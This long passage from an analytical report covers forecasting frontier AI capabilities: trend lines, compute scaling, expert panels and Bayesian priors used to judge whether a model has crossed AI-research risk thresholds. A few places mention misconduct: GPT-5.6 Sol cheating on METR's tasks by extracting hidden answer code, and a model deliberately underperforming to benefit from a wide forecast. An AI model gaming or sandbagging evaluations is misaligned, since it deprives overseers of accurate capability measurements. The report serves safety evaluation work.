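Using the wrong date can also skew the forecast. Developers test models before release, sometimes long before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training had finished between July and October 2026. Because the trend line uses release dates, it already includes the usual wait between training and release. If a developer enters the day training finished instead of the expected release date, and the wait is four months, the forecast at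 the 131-day pace comes out almost a full doubling too low. This mistake would matter especially for AI research thresholds, because they apply to models that a company uses only internally.

### Where the trend bends

The choice of window matters because progress has not been steady. The best evidence of this comes from ECI. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace, fitted two straight lines meeting at each date, and kept the pair with the smallest squared errors. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up of about 90%.

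A trend with a bend always fits better than a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent trend scored better on both criteria, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data were 5.7 times as probable under the bent trend as under the straight one. It also scored better in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets. The size of the change is much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons gave a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

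The speed-up raises a forecast made one year ahead by about 7 points on the ECI scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is set at 150. Extending the older slope from there gives a record of about 158 in August 2026, and the newer slope gives about 165. The difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a single break is a simplification, because a real acceleration may be gradual. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later models, added one more observation and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly on models released within six months after the fitted data ended, which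 is close to how far ahead a threshold forecast needs to look.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. (Reasoning models work through a problem in a long written chain of steps before answering.) Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Moss reached a similar conclusion when he compared trend shapes on METR's data.

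If reasoning models caused the acceleration, a forecaster should use only the reasoning line for a new frontier model, but the timing doesn't quite fit that explanation. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, points out that the faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. Several non-reasoning models already lie on the faster line. Epoch's analysts are also cautious about the cause, noting that heavier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), longer reasoning and greater use of computing power when answering all arrived within a few months of each other.

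The cause matters because it affects whether the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. The newest evidence shows growth speeding up instead, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR reported that scores on the company's AECI had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the comparison period.

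That estimate also depended on unreleased models. Infobae reports that an earlier figure of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included them. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as a one-time step up at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. After a one-time step, the next model should continue at the old slope from a higher starting point, whereas with a steeper slope, the gap between the old trend and the new one keeps widening. An outside evaluator may be unable to tell which case applies without the data the developer already has.

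For a forecast six months ahead, the evidence favours a slope fitted to models since 2024, with the slower slopes tested as alternatives. The case is weaker for research ability than for mathematics or programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by reward. Epoch's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration. But much of research is hard to check automatically, and a forecaster who applies the faster trend to it is assuming a speed-up that nobody has measured there.

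### What training compute can predict

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, causes progress, unlike release dates. Researchers know in some detail how it affects one quantity, a language model's loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls as a power of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI wants to use in shared thresholds.

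Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined the law in 2022. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, give their formula as

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text. With the best division, the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ / (α + β). If both exponents were 0.3, for example, ten times as much compute would remove about 29% of that part.

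A forecaster can therefore predict loss well, but loss does not determine what a model can do. It is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which bears on whether a model can debug an experiment. Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of them, and at 99.9% in 90%. Modest, steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in the success rate, and the loss formula can't predict that jump because it doesn't give error rates per step.

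Researchers have had some success predicting scores directly. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen found in 2024 that compute predicts average performance across a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones. A threshold evaluation with a few dozen tasks is closer to an individual task than to a large collection.

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational scaling laws", which replace loss with measures of ability and use existing models instead of training a new series. They start with a table of models and benchmark scores. Principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of columns that capture most of the variation, reduces each model's row to a few numbers. The first combination explains about 80% of the variation, which suggests that most benchmarks reflect one general ability. A forecaster then fits a straight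 line to show how these numbers rise with the logarithm of compute within a family of models trained by the same recipe, and an S-shaped curve to convert the numbers into a score on each benchmark.

A trend line relating compute to performance applies only within a family of models, because each training recipe has its own line. Using compute to forecast a model from a new family therefore requires first working out how efficient the new recipe is. That means running several benchmarks on the model or its smaller relatives, so the forecast is no longer made before testing. If the forecaster uses an older family's line instead, the prediction will miss any improvement in training methods and be too low.

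Those improvements have been large. The rows below, from a table in Epoch's analysis, list estimates of training compute (in units of 10²⁴ operations) alongside horizons from METR's first task suite.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 | 2 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 18 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 54 minutes |
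| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 137 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 110 minutes |

The first four models had similar compute, but their horizons differ by a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings. GPT-4 had more than four times the compute of gpt-oss-120b and an eighth of its horizon. xAI's Grok 4 had several times the compute of GPT-5 and a slightly shorter horizon. Compute clearly matters when other factors stay the same, but very few of them did between 2023 and 2025.

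OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. A forecast that relied on compute would therefore have predicted a lower ECI score for GPT-5. GPT-5 instead scored 150 to GPT-4.5's 137, a gain that would take ten months at the trend rate since April 2024.

This is partly because pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, now accounts for less of a model's ability. The reinforcement learning that follows uses a growing share of compute, which is hard to estimate from outside. Epoch AI assumed that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used between 10% and 100% as much compute as its pre-training. Models also use compute when answering, and users can often set how much. ECI lists GPT-5 at its "high" setting, while METR's early figure is for "medium". The same amount of training compute can therefore correspond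 to several levels of ability, and a threshold evaluation should test the highest.

Outsiders have no reliable public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Even for 2025, Epoch AI gives no compute figure for o3 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and notes only that Claude Opus 4.5 very likely used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5 has an interval from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. It derives its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a blog post in which Anthropic's chief executive said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". For some models, including GPT-4o, the only compute figures are inferred from benchmark scores, so using them to predict benchmark scores would be circular. Epoch keeps these figures in its notes and out of the compute column.

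A developer doesn't have this problem, because it knows its own compute. It can also train small models with the new recipe, test them and extrapolate upwards, which avoids the difficulty with model families. This is probably the best use of compute in a forecast, but outside evaluators can't reproduce it without the company's records. Even an accurate compute figure would not have predicted Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR said it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, The Indian Express reports.

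### Starting from the predecessor

A forecaster can add the typical gain between releases to the score of the previous model in the same series, without explaining what drives progress. Developers already reason this way when they compare a new model with one they have judged safe. The method suits mid-sized models, for which the trend among record-setting models gives forecasts that are too high, and it doesn't require a compute estimate.

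On METR's first task suite, the time horizon grew by uneven amounts from one Claude model to the next. It grew by 0.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 0.7 between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In the larger Opus line, it grew by 0.4 from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, then by 1.3 from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. The average step is 0.7 doublings, which would take a model with a 12-hour horizon to about 20 hours. The smallest step would take it to 16 hours and the largest to 30. Growth is still uneven after adjusting for the time between releases, with implied doubling times ranging from 83 to 206 days. Version numbers don't help predict the size of a step either, because companies choose them.

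This approach also carries over the predecessor's measurement error. If the previous model's reading has a standard error of one doubling, as the running example assumes, the forecast has a variance of at least 1 before adding any uncertainty about the step, compared with 0.64 for the running example's forecast. Fitting a line through many models averages out much of this error, which is the main reason to prefer it when enough comparable models exist. The predecessor method doesn't work when a company introduces a larger size of model, because that model has no predecessor in its own line.

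Scores on cheap benchmarks can predict a new model's results better than its release date or compute, provided someone has already run those benchmarks on the model. Pimpale and colleagues compared four ways of predicting a model's score on a benchmark, using 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points for predictions from the first principal component of the model's other scores, 8.0 from its rating in a public contest, 10.2 from its compute and 14.6 from its release date.

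### From release date to research tasks in two steps

A forecaster can use the link between benchmarks even before anyone has tested the new model. Pimpale and colleagues predict a general measure of ability from the release date, then predict performance on a particular benchmark from that measure. Their measure is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

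The calculation for a new model has two fitted equations:

rating = c × release date + d

score = S(e × rating + f)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to the benchmark's maximum. The researchers fit the straight line only to models that set a record, because they want to forecast the frontier. They fit the curve to every model with both a rating and a benchmark score, assuming that the link between general ability and a particular skill is the same for weak and strong models.

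Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-shaped curve in the release date. A forecaster could fit that curve directly, but fitting the two equations separately lets each use different data. Few frontier models have scores on any one demanding benchmark, but nearly all have a public rating, so the first equation can be fitted to many more models than a direct fit could use. The second equation then needs scores on the demanding benchmark only for models of varied ability, including older ones.

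To choose a forecasting method, the researchers sorted the 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the early groups and predicted the next one. The table gives each method's typical error on frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
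| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute on both two-step routes. The researchers suggest that release date reflects better training methods as well as growing compute, which fits the pattern in Epoch's table. The principal component did slightly better than the rating, but they used the rating for their forecasts because most frontier models have a rating.

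The researchers applied the method to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks close to the work that AI research thresholds describe. A score of 1 matches human experts, and they set the curve's maximum at 1.67 by averaging the RE-Bench creators' estimates of the best achievable results. METR supplied scores for eight models. They forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1 around December 2026. The 95% interval for reaching 1 runs from August 2025 to May 2033. With only eight models and an assumed maximum, forecasting through the ratings could not make up for the shortage of research data.

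The forecast also depends on how much effort testers put into getting good results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. For January 2026, they forecast 54% with simple setups and 87% with the best. A developer that tests its new model with a carefully tuned setup should not compare the result with a forecast fitted to simple ones, because it will mistake gains from the setup for improvements in the model.

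The researchers acknowledge two further limits. Most of their models came from the period when pre-training drove progress, so they warned that the forecasts might be too low if models learned to use more compute when answering. Elo ratings are also meaningful only relative to the other models in the contest. They reflect which answers people like, and it is far from obvious that this should track research engineering. Elo ratings correlated with the principal component at an R² of 0.74, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

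### When the predictor shares tasks with the test

The update formula treats the forecast and the evaluation as separate sources of information. They are not separate if the forecaster uses the new model's scores on tests that overlap with the threshold evaluation, which is similar to counting the trend twice.

Overlap between benchmarks can be easy to miss. METR says it built its time-horizon suite partly from RE-Bench, so an evaluator who predicts a model's time horizon from its RE-Bench score and then confirms the prediction with METR's suite is partly checking the model's results against themselves. Two benchmarks with no tasks in common can still share faults. If both rely on short programming problems with automatic scoring, a model that is unusually good at such problems will score higher on both, and neither score will show how it copes with open-ended research.

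Suppose that in the running example a cheap benchmark, converted into hours, also gives an estimate of 64 hours with a standard error of one doubling. If its errors are independent of the main evaluation's, adding it raises the probability that the model is above the threshold from 19% to 35%. If the two tests share all their errors, the probability stays at 19%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 25%. The evaluators need to estimate that correlation, and they can do so only from earlier models' results on both tests.

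Pimpale and colleagues removed the target benchmark from the table before computing the principal component used to predict it, so that the benchmark did not help predict itself. An evaluator can likewise remove from the predictor any tasks that also appear in the threshold test. This excludes some of the best predictors, because threshold evaluations also rely on the long research tasks that are most useful for forecasting.

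## How wide the forecast should be

The methods above all give a central estimate, but an evaluator also needs to know how far from it the new model is likely to fall. In the running example, the forecast's standard deviation is 0.8 doublings, and getting this number wrong by a factor of two can reverse the verdict.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

If the sources of error are independent, their variances add:

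prediction variance = scatter + line + curve

Scatter is the variance of models released on the same date around the true trend. The line term is the uncertainty in the fitted line, which is based on only a few models. The curve term is the disagreement between trend shapes or fitting periods that explain the past about equally well.

The running example uses standard deviations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.48 doublings. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real model. Their squares, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.23, add up to 0.64, whose square root is 0.8.

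Measurement error makes it hard to estimate the scatter from past models. When a straight line is fitted by release date to the five 2025 models in METR's January estimates, the typical gap between a model and the line is only 0.3 doublings. METR's intervals imply a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 doublings for each model, which would produce more scatter than that on its own if the errors were independent. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a likely reason is that METR gives every model the same tasks. A batch that happens to be easy for AI systems raises all the horizons together, which shifts the line without adding scatter. The five models were also at or near the record when they were released, and models in general vary more. Setting the scatter at 0.5 doublings leaves some room for both effects.

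For a straight line, regression theory gives the line term as

s² × (1/n + d² / S)

where s is the scatter around the line, n is the number of models in the fit, d is the time between the new model's release and the average release date of those models, and S is the sum of their own squared distances from that average. Because d is squared, the uncertainty grows quickly outside the data. Suppose that s is 0.5 and that eleven models, the number of record-setters in METR's January estimates, came out at even intervals over two years. The line's standard deviation is then 0.15 doublings in the middle of the period, 0.28 at the last model, 0.39 six months later and 0.5 after a year.

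The curve term needs a list of candidate trends and a weight for each. Its variance is the weighted average of the squared distances between each trend's forecast and their mean. METR's three doubling times from different starting years gave forecasts of 23, 32 and 50 hours for a model released 183 days after a 12-hour one. With equal weights, the standard deviation of those forecasts is 0.46 doublings, and it rises to 0.92 for a model released a year after the 12-hour one. Adding the scatter and line terms gives the whole forecast a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings at six months and about 1.2 at a year, so a developer can't reuse the width it calculated for its previous model unless it has newer data to fit.

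Better statistics won't reduce the curve term much. Besides his four trend shapes, Moss tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data did not move his estimate of that date from his prior. He concluded about the choice of shape, "Your priors rule here." A forecaster who reports only the best-fitting curve's interval treats the curve term as zero.

### What the width does to the verdict

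In the table, the forecast stays at 16 hours and the reading at 64 hours, as in the running example, and only the forecast's standard deviation varies. The last column gives the reading at which the probability of being above the 40-hour threshold would be one half.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Probability of being above the threshold, forecast alone | Weight on the evaluation | Posterior median | Probability after the reading | Reading needed for one half |
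|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 doublings | 0.05% | 0.14 | 19 hours | 0.2% | about 12,000 hours |
| 0.8 doublings | 5% | 0.39 | 27 hours | 19% | 168 hours |
| 1.6 doublings | 20% | 0.72 | 43 hours | 55% | 57 hours |

If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, the evaluation is close to useless, because no reading that METR's tasks could produce would change the developer's mind. At 1.6 doublings, the model has probably reached the threshold. The conclusion changes from "probably not reached" to "probably reached" at about 1.4 doublings.

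Leaving out a source of error has a similar effect. A forecaster who counts only the scatter between models gets a probability of 2%. Adding the uncertainty in the line raises it to 8%, and adding the disagreement between curves raises it to 19%. Each omission makes the forecast look more precise and, in this example, the model look safer.

But a wider prior can be less cautious. If the numbers are swapped, so that the trend points to 64 hours and the evaluation measures 16, the probability of being above the threshold is 86% with a standard deviation of 0.4, 43% with 0.8 and 19% with 1.6. The probability falls because a wider forecast lets one low test result outweigh the trend. Such cases will become more common as trends pass the thresholds, and in them a model that underperforms on purpose benefits from a wide forecast.

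### How past forecasts fared

An evaluator can check a forecast's width against earlier forecasts whose dates have passed. The gap between a forecast and a later reading includes the forecast's error and the reading's error, so its variance is V + E. With the running example's numbers, a typical gap would be 1.3 doublings even if the forecaster had judged the uncertainty correctly.

The most systematic check is the back-test by Pimpale and colleagues, in which the two best methods had typical errors of 8.2 and 9.5 percentage points on frontier models. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 80% success on tasks of about 70 minutes to 50% on tasks of 12 hours. Near the middle of a curve that shallow, an error of 8.2 points corresponds to about 0.8 doublings of task length. The match with the running example is a coincidence, and the back-test's six benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and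 reasoning, but the comparison suggests that 0.4 doublings would be too narrow.

The true error is probably larger than the back-test error. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and the researchers say they have little evidence about longer ones. They also compared six methods on the same data and quoted the errors of the winners, which makes a method that won by luck look more accurate than it is.

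Their SWE-bench Verified forecasts for January 2026, made eleven months ahead, are a harder test. They forecast 87% for the best setups, and Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available that January. The forecast was about six points too high, which is within the back-test's typical error, though the researchers had feared it would be too low. Published scores can't test their 54% forecast for simple setups, because developers report results from carefully tuned ones.

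Forecasts of time horizons are harder to score. In February 2026 one analyst estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. The analyst added four newer benchmarks to ECI and related the resulting ability scores to METR's horizons for eight recent models. The fitted value for Opus 4.6 was far above 7.9 hours, the average guess of the analyst's Twitter followers, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The analyst suspected that Anthropic had published its most flattering results, and so settled on 8.7 hours.

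Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores. Adding this one model lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of another benchmark. It also reversed the order of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, with the new estimates putting Codex slightly ahead. A prior that depends this much on one model's scores needs a wider interval than the regression alone gives.

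METR's later figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, which makes the 8.7-hour estimate 0.46 doublings too low. But when Barry left out the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the estimate 0.28 doublings too high. The difference came almost entirely from the public RE-Bench tasks, which are the closest to AI research. On one of these, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry attributed the change to the large effect a few tasks can have on a horizon.

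GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, is even harder to use as a test. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), METR reports that it detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs, so the choice of scoring rule could make the same forecast too high or too low.

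The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a clearer example of a trend that changed while it was being forecast. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time, under a fixed limit on how much text a model can process. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

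That three-month revision alone would have added about one doubling to a one-year forecast, since an eight-month pace gives 1.5 doublings a year and a 4.7-month pace gives 2.6. AISI had also checked whether any single model was driving its newer estimate by leaving out each one in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The earlier estimate of eight months lies far outside that range, and the next two models also broke the trend. This kind of check measures how sensitive the trend line is to individual models, so a narrow range doesn't show that the slope will hold.

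AISI says that its curve is not a prediction, and it can't tell how far above the trend the two models are because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Mythos Preview had much less effect on the neighbouring trend in software, where including it shortened AISI's estimate of the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons only from 4.2 months to 4.0. A width taken from the record in one field may therefore be wrong for another, and neither of these fields is AI research.

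### Forecasts by people

Developers may prefer to ask experts, who can consider factors that a fitted line leaves out. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions). Its panels have mostly underestimated AI.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved only five of 15 problems. The standard error of such a score is about 12 points, so luck could explain part of the surprise but probably not all of it.

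The Forecasting Research Institute had already reported the same pattern in September 2025, using forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, to the gold-medal result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

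The panel's forecast of METR's 80% horizon is the most useful here because the running example uses the same kind of measure. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's median and came close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

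The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original long-run estimate, when the doubling time in recent data appeared to be about four months. At the faster pace, the record would have reached nearly six hours by the end of the year. The panel would have done better on this question by extending the recent trend, which is some evidence for using a fitted trend as the prior instead of a poll. The median expert also forecast that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. Getting there from 3 hours 6 minutes takes 1.4 doublings, or about six months at the recent pace.

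### Whether the errors run one way

If forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, an evaluator only needs to widen the prior. If they are usually too low, the evaluator should also move the centre upwards, because widening alone doesn't correct the bias.

The case for moving the forecast is strongest for recent straight-line trends and for panels of people. AISI's two estimates were too low, as were most of the institute's medians. In the newest evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a roughly twofold speed-up, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

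If time horizons sped up by the same factor as AECI, a forecast made six months ahead with the 89-day doubling time would be about two doublings too low, or two and a half standard deviations in the running example. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from the growing use of AI in research. If so, the next forecasts will probably also be too low, because better models would keep speeding up the work on their successors. Outsiders can't check this closely, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

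Forecasts that build in acceleration can instead run too high. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff, predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual figure was about 75%, according to a commenter on a post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Another commenter read the scenario's accelerating curve as giving an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, so that curve was too high by at least 1.4 doublings.

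Benchmark performance also differs from performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that both METR's trend and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He points to OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the trend or the forecasts would predict.

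OpenAI's published success rates on its own research tasks allow a rough check. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, alongside the rise on two-to-four-hour tasks described earlier. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. These fits are crude, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but they are consistent with Naam on slow growth at 80% success, and the growth at 50% is close to the benchmark trend. At 50%, OpenAI's results differ from the benchmark results mostly in level. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, several times what OpenAI's agents managed on the company's own research in October.

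The direction of the correction therefore depends on what the threshold measures. If the threshold is stated in METR's hours, as in the running example, the record supports centring the forecast above the long-run straight line. If it is stated as the ability to do a researcher's job, a forecast taken directly from METR's trend is probably too high, and the evaluator should convert it to research tasks before using it.

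Suppose the developer in the running example finds that its last four forecasts were 0.5 doublings too low on average. Moving the centre up by 0.5 raises the probability of being above the threshold from 19% to 35%. Keeping the centre where it is and adding 0.5² to the variance raises it to 29%. But four misses are weak evidence of a bias. Each has a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings, so their average has a standard error of 0.64, and an average miss of 0.5 could easily be chance. If all four came from the same speed-up, they are even weaker evidence about the next model.

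Moving the centre makes most sense when the developer can name a cause for the misses and expects it to continue. Even then, the developer should check which slope it is using. Switching from the 196-day doubling time to the 89-day one already raises the centre by 1.1 doublings for a model six months ahead. If the developer also corrected for the older line's misses, it would count the same acceleration twice.

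## When a result departs sharply from the trend

Moving or widening a forecast helps when models tend to land a little off the trend line. It helps less with the rare model that lands far above the line, because a normal prior attributes most of any departure, however large, to measurement error.

Suppose the evaluation in the running example gives 256 hours instead of 64. That reading alone implies a 99.6% probability that the model is above the 40-hour threshold. Combining it with the 16-hour forecast lowers the posterior median to 47 hours and the probability to 65%. The update formula moves the estimate 39% of the way from the forecast to the reading, whether the two are one doubling apart or four.

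The formula also gives the same confidence in both cases, because the posterior's standard deviation depends only on the two variances. It stays at 0.62 doublings, and the 95% interval runs from 20 to 110 hours. That interval contains neither the forecast nor the reading. An official who received only the median and the interval could not tell that the two sources differed by a factor of 16.

### Checking for conflict

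Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, meaning the data support values that had almost no probability under the prior. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) describes a check that Evans and Moshonov developed in 2006. Before the evaluation is run, the prior implies a distribution for its result. The check is to calculate the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as improbable as the observed one. A very small probability suggests that the prior is wrong.

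In the running example, readings should scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 1.28 doublings (the square root of V + E). A reading of 64 hours is two doublings above the forecast, or 1.6 standard deviations. The probability of a result at least that far from the forecast, in either direction, is 12%, which is unremarkable. A reading of 256 hours is 3.1 standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of 0.2% by the same measure.

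Evans and Moshonov's procedure checks the statistical model of the data first, and checks the prior only if the model passes. For a threshold evaluation, this means looking for faults in the test before concluding that the trend forecast was wrong. A surprising score can have a mundane explanation, such as cheating, which GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks.

The check is weak when the evaluation is noisy. If the evaluation's standard error were two doublings instead of one, the 256-hour reading would be only 1.9 standard deviations above the forecast, and an alarm set at two would not go off. Even with a standard error of one doubling, a reading has to exceed 94 hours to set off the alarm, so a model with a true horizon of 64 hours would set it off only 29% of the time. The alarm also doesn't provide a new probability that the model is above the threshold. Someone still has to decide how much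 weight to give the forecast after seeing the result.

### Priors that give way

Clinical researchers settle that question in advance. A company testing a drug has often run earlier trials in the same disease, each with a placebo group. It can reuse those results and give placebo to fewer new patients, but the new patients may differ from the old ones. *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) proposes a prior with two parts. The main part is a forecast for the new placebo group, based on the earlier trials and wide enough to allow for the differences between them. The other part is vague, so it barely constrains the result, and it takes over if the forecast fails.

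*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial by the drug company Novartis in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials gave a prior for the placebo response equivalent to data from about 43 patients, 11 of whom improved, so Novartis could limit the new placebo group to six patients. One of the six improved, in line with the forecast.

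If five of the six had improved, Novartis's prior would still have given an estimated response rate of 33%, because it carries as much weight as data from 43 patients. If that prior instead gets 90% of the probability, and a component that treats every response rate as equally likely gets the other 10%, five improvements out of six raise the second component's share to 67% and the estimate to 61%. With Novartis's actual result, that share falls to about 4% and the estimate barely changes.

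The same construction works for time horizons:

prior = (1 − q) × trend component + q × wide component

Let the trend component be the running example's forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, and let the wide component have the same centre and a standard deviation of 3 doublings. Each component updates separately by the usual formula. Their shares then change according to how well each predicted the reading:

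new q = q × f₂ / ((1 − q) × f₁ + q × f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities of the reading under the trend and wide components, as forecast before the evaluation. For a reading of 256 hours, f₂ is 24 times f₁. If q starts at 10%, it rises to 73%. The posterior median then rises from 47 hours to about 141, and the probability of being above the threshold rises from 65% to 90%. For a reading of 64 hours, that probability rises only from 19% to 25%.

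| Initial share on the wide component (q) | Probability of being above 40 hours after a 64-hour reading | After a 256-hour reading | Share on the wide component after a 256-hour reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 65% | 0% |
| 2% | 20% | 76% | 33% |
| 10% | 25% | 90% | 73% |
| 30% | 36% | 96% | 91% |

Even a small share matters a good deal when the reading is extreme, and does little harm otherwise. If the developer again declares the threshold reached once the probability passes one half, a 10% share lowers the required reading from 168 hours to 113. The developer then misses a model whose true value is 256 hours 12% of the time, compared with 27% under the normal prior, while false alarms for a true value of 16 hours stay at about 0.2%. The developer still misses a model whose true value is 64 hours about 80% of the time, down from 92%.

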